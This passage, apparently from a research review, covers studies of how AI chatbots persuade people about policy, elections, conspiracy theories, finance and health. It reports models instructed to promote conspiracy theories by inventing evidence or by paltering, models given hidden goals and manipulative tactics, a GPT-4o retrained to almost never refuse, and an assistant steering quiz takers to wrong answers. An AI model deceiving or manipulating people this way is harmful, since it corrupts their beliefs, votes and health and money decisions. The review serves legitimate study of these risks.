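The 2025 study compared AI systems with each other. To find out whether the volume of information also explained the lead over human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the debaters' pace and message length. It had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and average around 51 words per message. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the overall average back to about 51.

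This erased the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 before, so the full-speed AI's lead did not come from longer conversations.

Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human. We would expect this pattern if the restriction mainly removed information.

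The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI systems. A line through these points had an R² of 0.89, meaning that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for less of it (75%), which suggests that false claims also contributed to the effect.

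The high R² does not mean that we could predict whether a particular person will change their mind, because each of the 13 points is an average over many conversations. Groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, including how much they wrote. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers considered both. But the slowed AI wrote less, waited longer and made fewer claims, so the experiment shows that some combination of these differences gave the AI its lead, and does not isolate the effect of the claims.

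Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or they had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open. Each claim may add a little to the case, as new evidence would for a careful reader. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

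Under the second explanation, adding claims would produce large gains at first and smaller ones later. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing a listener's mind. The chance that at least one succeeds is 23% with 5 claims, 46% with 12 and 85% with 37. The researchers' line also implies shrinking gains, because they plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40.

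If people take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a chatbot could persuade them by padding its messages with weak or irrelevant facts. If most of the persuasion instead comes from one argument that suits the person, a system that could identify that argument early would need very few claims, and limiting message length would offer little protection.

Research on conspiracy theories provides some evidence that well-matched arguments matter. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then argued against the theory, and belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers also tested changes to one feature of the conversation at a time. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it turned to stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell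 by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people instead of persuading them, it dropped most of its rapport-building and did just as well as with its original instructions.

Another version of the AI wrote messages about half as long, with 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and was no less effective. At the 0.3 points per claim found in the political experiments, making eight or nine fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. The estimated effect was instead 2.7 points larger, with a 95% range from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. A single message that answered the person's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

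So facts and reasoning were essential in this setting, but more of them was not clearly better. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it. The comparison with politics is loose, partly because the two teams counted claims differently. The topics also differ, since a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific points that an AI can answer directly, while an opinion about a tax or a railway may depend on many considerations, so a longer list of facts could be more useful there.

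### Do people just argue back less?

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a fast, long reply may also persuade because it gives people little chance to think of objections. The AI's 294-word reply arrives at once and contains five or six claims, so a participant who answers one leaves the others unanswered. A debater takes a minute and a half to send 54 words, which contain perhaps one claim to dispute.

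The experiment with the slowed AI can't rule this out, since shorter and slower messages also give people more opportunity to object. The study of conspiracy theories is some evidence against it, because halving the messages' length did not reduce their effect. A more direct test would keep the long messages but ask participants to write down an objection before continuing.

The idea that people simply defer to machines has less support. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that the AI was more effective with people who trusted AI more, but it still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with low trust. Confident language does not explain the AI's lead over human persuaders either. In the 2026 contests, the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did but also hedged less, and controlling for these differences did not reduce its advantage.

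### Would larger models persuade more?

Researchers often measure a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute varied by a factor of more than 10,000 across the models in the 2025 study. The smallest model shifted people's views by about 1 point, and the largest Llama model shifted them by 8 to 9 points.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. The relationship was clearest among the open models, which Hackenburg and colleagues had all given the same conversational training. It was too weak to detect among commercial models, whose developers each use their own methods. For example, by outside estimates, xAI used about 12 times as much compute for Grok-3 as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, but Grok-3 moved people by 9.1 points, less than the 11.8 points for the March 2025 version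 of GPT-4o.

At a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, one extra point of persuasion requires about four times as much compute. The researchers predicted that a model with 100 times the compute of the leading systems of early 2025 would gain 3.2 points, slightly less than OpenAI gained by changing the post-training of GPT-4o.

Size matters even less for single messages. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on American policy issues and tested the messages on nearly 26,000 people. Bocconi University reported that the average message moved readers by 5.8 points, about as much as one by a human writer. The leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the researchers expected a further tenfold increase to add less than 1 point. Larger models did better mainly because they more often wrote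 something coherent and on topic. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size made no difference. Size continued to help in conversation, perhaps because following what another person says and answering it is a harder task.

These forecasts assume that developers only make models larger. Developers also change how they train models, and newer systems seem to supply more information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study. The two studies covered some of the same issues, but the older figure includes small models and strategies that used few facts, so progress may not explain all of the difference.

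Even so, the effects have not grown dramatically. The leading models of late 2025 and 2026 moved people by about 13 points in the contests with human experts, less than the 15.9 points estimated for the best combination in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed.

Reading speed may also limit how much more persuasive a denser conversation can be. The AI in the 2026 contests wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (about 6.5 messages of 294 words each). Reading them at 240 words a minute would take eight minutes of a conversation that typically lasted 14. People would have to stay longer or skim if a model wrote twice as much, and a model that wrote the same amount would have to make better claims to be more persuasive.

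## Does it work on most people, topics and countries?

The effects described so far are averages over hundreds or thousands of people, so AI persuasion could still fail for some groups or topics. When researchers broke down their results by issue, personal background and country, they found some effect in almost every group, but its size varied a lot. The topic and people's starting opinions seem to have mattered more than their politics or age.

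### Policy issues and social groups

In the 2026 contests with human experts, the AI systems were ahead on all ten British policy issues. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, depending on the issue. They also divided the participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, for a total of 49 groups. In 45 of these groups, the AI's lead was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. It ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

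These figures show the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect. Across all the issues, the different kinds of human persuader moved people by about 5 to 10 points on average, so the AI's total effect was usually well above its lead. Every participant appears once in each of the 14 divisions, so the 45 results overlap and are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be.

The lead clearly depended on two of the 14 traits: people's starting opinion and how much they knew about the issue. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of this difference. Knowledge mattered less, with a lead of 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

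The AI won over 48% of participants who began opposed to the stance, while the human groups won over between 24% and 34%. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 counts the same as someone who moved from 5 to 95, so the 48% does not show how many of the people the AI won over had firmly opposed the stance.

The ten issues may also be easier to argue than most political questions, because the debaters voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively. The 707 stances in the 2025 study are better evidence that AI can persuade people on many topics, although they too were on policy questions where reasonable people disagree.

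### Who moves most?

Comparing groups one trait at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations of traits. For example, trust in AI might matter a great deal among people who rarely use it and hardly at all among people who use it every day. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a method called a causal forest to examine many traits together. Their data came from Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

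A causal forest consists of many decision trees. To build one tree, a computer splits the participants by a trait, such as high or low trust in AI, and then splits each group again by another trait. It looks for the splits that best separate people who are easy to persuade from those who are not. Within each final group, it compares how belief changed among participants who heard the AI argue for the theory and those who heard it argue against it. A few unusual participants can skew one tree's estimates, so the computer builds many trees from random portions of the data and averages their estimates.

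This gives an estimated gap for each person. If belief in the theory rises by 15 points among people with your traits when the AI argues for it and falls by 13 when the AI argues against it, your estimated gap is 28 points. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. Because the gap adds up movement in both directions, a single conversation moved people by about half as much on average, or roughly 9 points in the least movable quarter and 20 in the most.

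Attitudes to AI best predicted how far people moved. The gap was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. Frequent users of AI were more resistant, by 4.2 points, possibly because they have seen more of its mistakes, but the researchers did not test this. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Women were somewhat easier to persuade than men, mainly when the AI argued against a theory. Party, conservatism, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with how far people moved.

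The conspiracy theory mattered about as much as the person. The gap was 38.7 points for the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an "inside job", and 18.3 points for a supposed cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. The researchers identified 18 common topics, but nearly half of the participants' descriptions fitted none of them, so the range across all theories could be wider.

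This analysis was exploratory and left out conversations in which the AI failed to argue for its assigned side. It included only people who started between 25 and 75 on the belief scale, and people who were certain either way might have responded differently. A causal forest can detect only differences that are associated with something the researchers measured. The least movable quarter moved 9 points on average, so they were not immovable as a group, but some of them may not have moved at all.

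### Candidates and ballot questions

Voters in a presidential race are hard to persuade because many have supported the same party for years and have already heard a lot about both candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around three national elections and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a 0–100 scale, talked with a chatbot that supported one of them, then rated their preference again. The researchers gave the chatbot each person's initial preference and instructed it to be respectful and rely on facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

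In a late 2024 study of more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and one supporting Donald Trump moved potential Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. These shifts were about four times as large as the effects of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but small compared with most people's distance from the other candidate. A Trump supporter who started at 10 out of 100 for Harris would end at about 14 after a 3.9-point shift.

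The researchers also ran an experiment in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the effect there reached double digits on the same scale. A natural explanation is that the issue was unfamiliar. Few voters had spent years thinking about psychedelics, so a conversation of a few minutes could supply much of what they had ever heard on the subject. They also didn't have to abandon a party to change their minds.

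However, it isn't always hard to shift people's choice of candidate. More than 1,500 Canadians talked with chatbots that supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in the week before the April 2025 election, and more than 2,100 Poles talked with chatbots that supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki before the presidential election that May. The effects in both countries were about three times as large as in the United States, which implies roughly 7 to 12 points. Carney had entered electoral politics only that year and Nawrocki had never held elected office, so voters may have had less settled views of them than of Trump. American voters may also be unusually attached to their parties. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the candidates, timing and participants all differed between countries.

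The chatbots seem to have persuaded people in a similar way in each place. When the researchers prevented the chatbot from using facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. This fits the British finding that providing information was the most persuasive strategy. Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots were better at persuading a candidate's opponents than at strengthening existing support. In Britain, too, people who began opposed moved further than people who already agreed.

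### Entrenched beliefs

Policy opinions and even candidate preferences may be easier to change than beliefs people have held for years against the advice of experts, such as conspiracy theories. Many psychologists have argued that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed that earlier attempts to correct them may instead have failed because the counterevidence was not compelling enough and did not address each person's own reasons.

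In one study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. With some, the model responded to their evidence and argued against the theory. With the control group, it discussed an unrelated subject. Arguing against the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%. Belief also fell among people with deeply entrenched views, and belief in conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered fell slightly.

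A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on the belief scale, which is still closer to belief than disbelief. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can weaken an entrenched belief in one conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can make the average believer give up that belief.

*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern, a notice of a possible problem. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analysis now covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%.

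Later experiments also make it unlikely that the result came from those errors. Some tested beliefs closely tied to politics or prejudice, which might seem especially hard to change. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. An AI that answered the specific claim each person believed reduced their confidence in it more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked about as well as tailoring the information. Belief fell most among the people who had been most convinced, although their belief also had the most room to fall.

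Prejudice did not prevent persuasion either. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue against it. Their belief in the theory fell substantially compared with two control groups. People who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews also became more favourable towards them.

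Chatbots can reduce belief even in conspiracy theories that are still emerging, according to *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026). Old theories might be easy for an AI to argue against because people have written so much about them, which gives the model plenty of counterevidence.

In all these experiments on committed believers, the AI argued against a belief that the evidence did not support, so the experiments do not show whether an AI could weaken an equally firm belief that is true.

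### Money, health and public policy

Most experiments cover politics or conspiracy theories, so they don't show whether AI is as persuasive on other topics. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is unusual because it compares three topics in three countries. The researchers used only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

In the policy task, participants considered a national question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum of money between a safer fund and a riskier one. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but had a greater risk of side effects. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, so nobody already had an opinion of them.

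Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one option and instructions not to deceive them. For others, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side. The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those whose first answer went against the side being promoted.

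| Subject | After reading cards | After talking with an AI with a hidden goal | After talking with an AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health. In the health task, the model with only a hidden goal won over slightly fewer people than the cards did, but the difference could be due to chance. That model was also significantly worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

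Opinions about health can still be changed, since the health cards alone persuaded 46% of people, more than the cards on either other subject. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were more convincing because they took the form of reviews by other users. They also suggest that safety training made the model cautious about health, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. So part of the difference between subjects comes from the design of the tasks and the behaviour of this particular model.

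Results also differed between countries. The difference was too large to put down to chance in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and either the United Kingdom or the United States, but in only 5 of the 12 between the United Kingdom and the United States. In the health and policy tasks, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, such as agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

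These differences describe how participants in each country responded to the whole exercise, because the researchers combined people who had talked with the AI and people who had only read the cards. They don't show whether AI is more or less persuasive in India. The policies and funds also varied by country, and a bonus of 180 rupees may not mean the same to a participant as one of 3 pounds or 3 dollars. To find out whether the AI's effect was different in India, the researchers would have to compare its advantage over the cards in each country.

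### Do different groups move in parallel?

Before most of these experiments, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argued in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that persuasion works in much the same way on different kinds of people. The book reviews survey experiments in which people received information about political issues. Supporters and opponents of a policy usually moved towards the position the information supported, and by similar small amounts. For example, the same argument for a policy might move opponents from 20 to 25 on the scale and supporters from 70 to 75, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

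This contradicts a popular belief that unwelcome evidence makes people's views more extreme. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck published 59 experiments on political advertising that showed a similar pattern. The effects were small whatever the advertisement, its sponsor or its audience.

Much of the evidence on AI fits this view. People's party, religion or age did not help predict how much an AI could change their belief in a conspiracy theory, and in the British studies, giving the AI personal details about them added less than half a point to its effect. These studies also show little sign that any large group moves away from the AI's position.

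People do not move exactly in parallel, however. Opponents tend to move further than supporters, which would bring the two sides closer together if both heard the same argument. How far people move also depends on their trust in AI, and the most movable quarter moves more than twice as far as the least movable, a gap too large to call similar. The shifts on policy issues are also larger than those Coppock and colleagues found for advertisements, so the evidence on AI supports parallel movement better than it supports the idea that persuasion is always minor.

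Coppock's argument is also about group averages. Like the subgroup results for AI, it doesn't show whether most people in a group changed their views a little or a few changed them a lot.

### Untested people and topics

The evidence supports the claim that a conversation with an AI shifts average opinion in the intended direction on most topics, provided that people have some doubt about the topic or the AI has good evidence on its side. It does not show that an AI moves nearly every person, because even the results for the smallest subgroups are averages. It also counts against the claim that current systems can convince anyone of anything in one conversation. In the finance task, participants had no attachment to either fund and the money was imaginary, yet 35% of those who initially favoured the fund the model wasn't promoting did not switch after talking with a model instructed to manipulate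 them.

The largest group missing from these studies is people who would refuse to talk to a chatbot, and comparing willing participants by age or party cannot show how those people would respond. The samples came mostly from online research platforms, so they probably include few people who rarely use the internet. The conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues accepted only people using a desktop or laptop computer. India was the only country in these experiments outside North America and Europe.

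Researchers have rarely tested beliefs that people can easily check or that are central to their lives, such as whether their religion is true, whether their spouse is faithful or whether they should hand over their savings. Anthropic's 2024 test with indisputable facts is one exception, and ratings barely changed. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need study. People in those settings may be lonely or distressed and may already trust the chatbot, so results from strangers discussing tax policy are a poor guide to how much a chatbot could change their minds.

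## Are people as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of truths?

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When the AI was free to lie and willing to argue for the theories, it raised belief in them about as much as it lowered it. The experiments tested whether AI systems do much worse when they argue for something false, which would give people some protection against anyone using AI to mislead them. AI systems might do worse if they persuade mainly by supplying facts, and the AI that argued with committed believers in conspiracy theories had the evidence on its side.

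### Why the truth might help

There is a "truth advantage" if arguing for a true claim persuades people better than arguing for a false one. We might expect one because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. Some psychologists also argue that people are less gullible than we tend to assume, and can often tell strong arguments from weak ones.

But a liar can invent evidence. Suppose someone wonders whether the Moon landings were faked, because the flag seems to wave in the film. An honest persuader has to explain how a flag can swing on its pole where there is no air, while a liar can quote a made-up confession from a studio technician. The honest explanation has an advantage only if the listener can tell that the confession is invented, and few people can check a dozen claims during a chat of five or ten minutes.

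### Arguing for and against the same theories

Participants chose the theory themselves and initially rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 scale. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the four experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so promoting a theory nearly always meant promoting a falsehood.

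Choosing undecided people made the comparison fairer. If the researchers had debunked theories to believers and promoted them to sceptics, any difference in persuasion might have come from the people rather than the arguments.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to almost never refuse requests. Belief averaged 55 at the start. Promotion raised it by 13.6 points, and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0).

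Debunking reduced belief by 22% of its starting level, close to the 20% in the 2024 study of committed believers. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced that study's results in two independent experiments.

The four experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated conversation. Leaving one out is reasonable when measuring large effects, but it matters more when testing whether two effects are equal. If ratings had drifted up by one point without any persuasion, promotion would really have added 12.6 points and debunking would have removed 13.1. A small advantage for truth could therefore have gone unnoticed.

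Participants didn't seem to sense that the promoting AI was less honest. They rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred the promoting AI because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so it supported their judgment while the debunking AI challenged it.

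Large changes in belief more often favoured the truth, which the averages did not show. Debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often produced small changes, which left people thinking that the theory might have some truth to it.

Part of this difference may come from the scale. People can rise by 40 points only if they start at 60 or below, and fall by 40 only if they start at 40 or above. Since the average was 55, more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

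### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Promoting the theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points, and debunking it lowered belief by 12.9 points.

One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

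In the third experiment, the researchers used the same model but no longer allowed it to invent evidence, telling it that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Debunking remained almost as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points.

The instruction reduced the share of false claims in GPT-4o's arguments for the theories from 23% to 6%. At about 12 checkable claims per conversation, that is a drop from nearly three false claims to fewer than one. Because the instruction gave GPT-4o no new information, the model seems to have already been able to identify which of its claims were doubtful.

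Promotion became less effective partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of these conversations. Instead, it often presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose by roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of the effect in the second experiment.

Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker promotion largely to the model's failure to follow its instructions. But judging by their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. The effect of promotion fell by about 7.3 points overall, and by roughly 4.3 points in the conversations where the model did as instructed. That leaves about 3 points for the failure to follow instructions. This split is approximate, because the model was probably more willing to argue for theories that had some true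 facts in their favour.

The comparison between the second and third experiments is also less reliable than a comparison within one experiment, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. The researchers did not preregister the third experiment, but they randomly assigned its participants to promotion or debunking, so there is firmer evidence that an AI told to be accurate was better at debunking than at promotion.

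This seems to conflict with the British political experiments, in which false claims seemed to be a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. The topics may explain the difference. Someone arguing for or against a new railway can find plenty of facts for either side, and so loses little persuasive force by giving up false claims. A false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence in its favour, so a persuader who has to be accurate may soon run out of strong arguments.

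### Misleading people with true statements

Costello and colleagues think that much of the remaining effect came from paltering, which means misleading someone with individually true statements. For example, the CIA tested LSD on people without their knowledge. An AI could describe that programme accurately to someone who wonders whether aircraft are spraying mind-altering chemicals today, even though the programme is no evidence that they are. The AI could also leave out that the white trails behind aircraft are condensation.

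The researchers tested whether promotion depended on false claims by looking at the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy in each of the first three experiments. Belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. These conversations were not a random sample and may have contained occasional false claims, but the results make it hard to argue that promotion works only when an AI tells many outright lies.

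Paltering isn't the only possible explanation. GPT-4o still made some false claims after the accuracy instruction, and some people may have taken its agreement with the theory as evidence. The researchers inferred paltering from the accuracy of the claims and did not measure how much each true but misleading statement changed people's minds.

Persuaders who are free to lie seem to rarely rely on paltering alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,563 conversations in which an AI or a person argued for an assigned answer to a reasoning question. Only 51 contained misleading statements without any false ones. The researchers who read a sample of the conversations agreed less about which ones contained misleading statements than about any other feature they looked for. A rule against false claims might therefore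 lead an AI to use more paltering, which people find harder to recognise.

### Ability and willingness

The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models at the time. Costello and colleagues left each developer's safeguards in place and again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
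|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its result therefore mostly reflects how willing it is to promote conspiracy theories, rather than how able it is. It is clearly persuasive, since it lowered belief by 14 points against its instructions. If someone removed its safeguards, as FAR.AI had done with GPT-4o, it might promote falsehoods as well as the other models did.

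The other three models were about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them, and debunking lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude had a larger effect when promoting theories, and Gemini when debunking them. So the models that usually followed their instructions were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. GPT-5.2 differed from the rest because of developers' choices rather than participants' judgment.

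Of the three models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. But with only three models, we can't tell whether Claude was more persuasive because of its accuracy, its style or something else. Gemini raised belief less on average partly because it argued for the theory less often.

All three raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They also wrote more, which fits the political experiments, where AI systems that supplied more information were more persuasive. The four models averaged about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as the ordinary GPT-4o.

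### Correcting the false claims

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues could not leave participants believing what the AI had told them. After the final questions, everyone who had heard the AI promote a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with a second AI, which had read the earlier conversation and refuted the first AI's false claims one by one.

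Corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, leaving it 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemical spraying ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, corrections also reversed the effect of promotion but did not undo the effect of debunking.

This is good evidence that people had not become attached to their new beliefs, at least within a few minutes, but weaker evidence that corrections would work as well in ordinary life. The researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and the correction came immediately and covered the exact claims they had just heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually not be told.

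The false arguments may also have kept some of their effect after they were corrected. In the second experiment, people who heard promotion and then a correction ended 3.2 points below their starting level, while those who heard only the debunking AI ended 12.9 points below theirs. The two groups heard different counterarguments, since the correction addressed particular false claims and the debunking AI made a full case against the theory. Even so, the comparison shows that a correction can return people to about their starting level without persuading them of the truth.

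### What people would say in public

A falsehood can do more harm if the people who believe it pass it on. Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment therefore wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. The posts were not published. Five AI models then rated how strongly each post supported or opposed the theory.

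Promotion and debunking had changed private beliefs by similar amounts with three of the four models, but debunking had a much larger effect on what people would post. After debunking, the share of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised the share who would post in support by just under 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini's effect was smaller still. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theory, the share who would post in support fell by 20.8 points.

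Costello and colleagues report that debunking had 28 times the effect of promotion across all conversations. That figure is a misleading measure of how people respond, because GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking had about three times the effect of promotion.

The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. As evidence, the difference between promotion and debunking was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position. A debunking AI may make people hesitate to post about a theory even when it doesn't change their minds.

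If people behave this way with real posts, falsehoods learned from an AI may spread less easily than corrections. But a belief that someone keeps quiet about can still influence how they vote or whether they take a medicine.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of falsehood, and participants had no financial reason to be right about them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people each took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and could earn money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who could earn money by persuading them.

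For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, but they could not search the web. In one conversation, Claude said that Charles Darwin sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, when it was the other way around.

People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows how that changed when they had a persuader.

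| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude changed people's accuracy more than the human persuaders did in both directions, raising it by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowering it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. This might suggest that falsehoods were slightly more persuasive than truths. But people chose Claude's recommended answer 89% of the time when it was right and only 46% when it was wrong, which looks like a large advantage for truth.

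Both comparisons are misleading, because most people would have chosen the right answer on their own. Without persuasion, about 30 of every 100 answers would have been wrong and about 70 right. Claude corrected about 12 of the wrong answers (41%) and changed about 15 of the right answers to wrong ones (22%). By this measure, the truth was about twice as persuasive. Human persuaders showed a similar pattern, correcting 26% of the wrong answers and changing 11% of the right ones.

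However, this advantage could come from what people already knew rather than from recognising the better argument in the conversation. Someone who gives the right answer often knows it, while someone who gives the wrong one may be guessing and have little reason to defend it.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced some of the questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone got 75.3% right. DeepSeek raised this to 83.6% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. The experiment had no new human persuaders, so DeepSeek was compared with those from the first. On the question types used in both experiments, DeepSeek was better than the humans at misleading people, but not reliably better at steering them to the truth.

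With each new quiz question, Claude became about 1.6 percentage points less successful at promoting wrong answers, but its success with right answers did not reliably decline. People also followed Claude's advice less often after it had argued for an answer that they were confident was wrong, whereas human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. Quiz takers could notice that Claude was unreliable only because they knew some of the answers, and Jones and colleagues found that people kept trusting a consistently wrong assistant when nobody told them the right answers.

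### From doubtful claims to obvious ones

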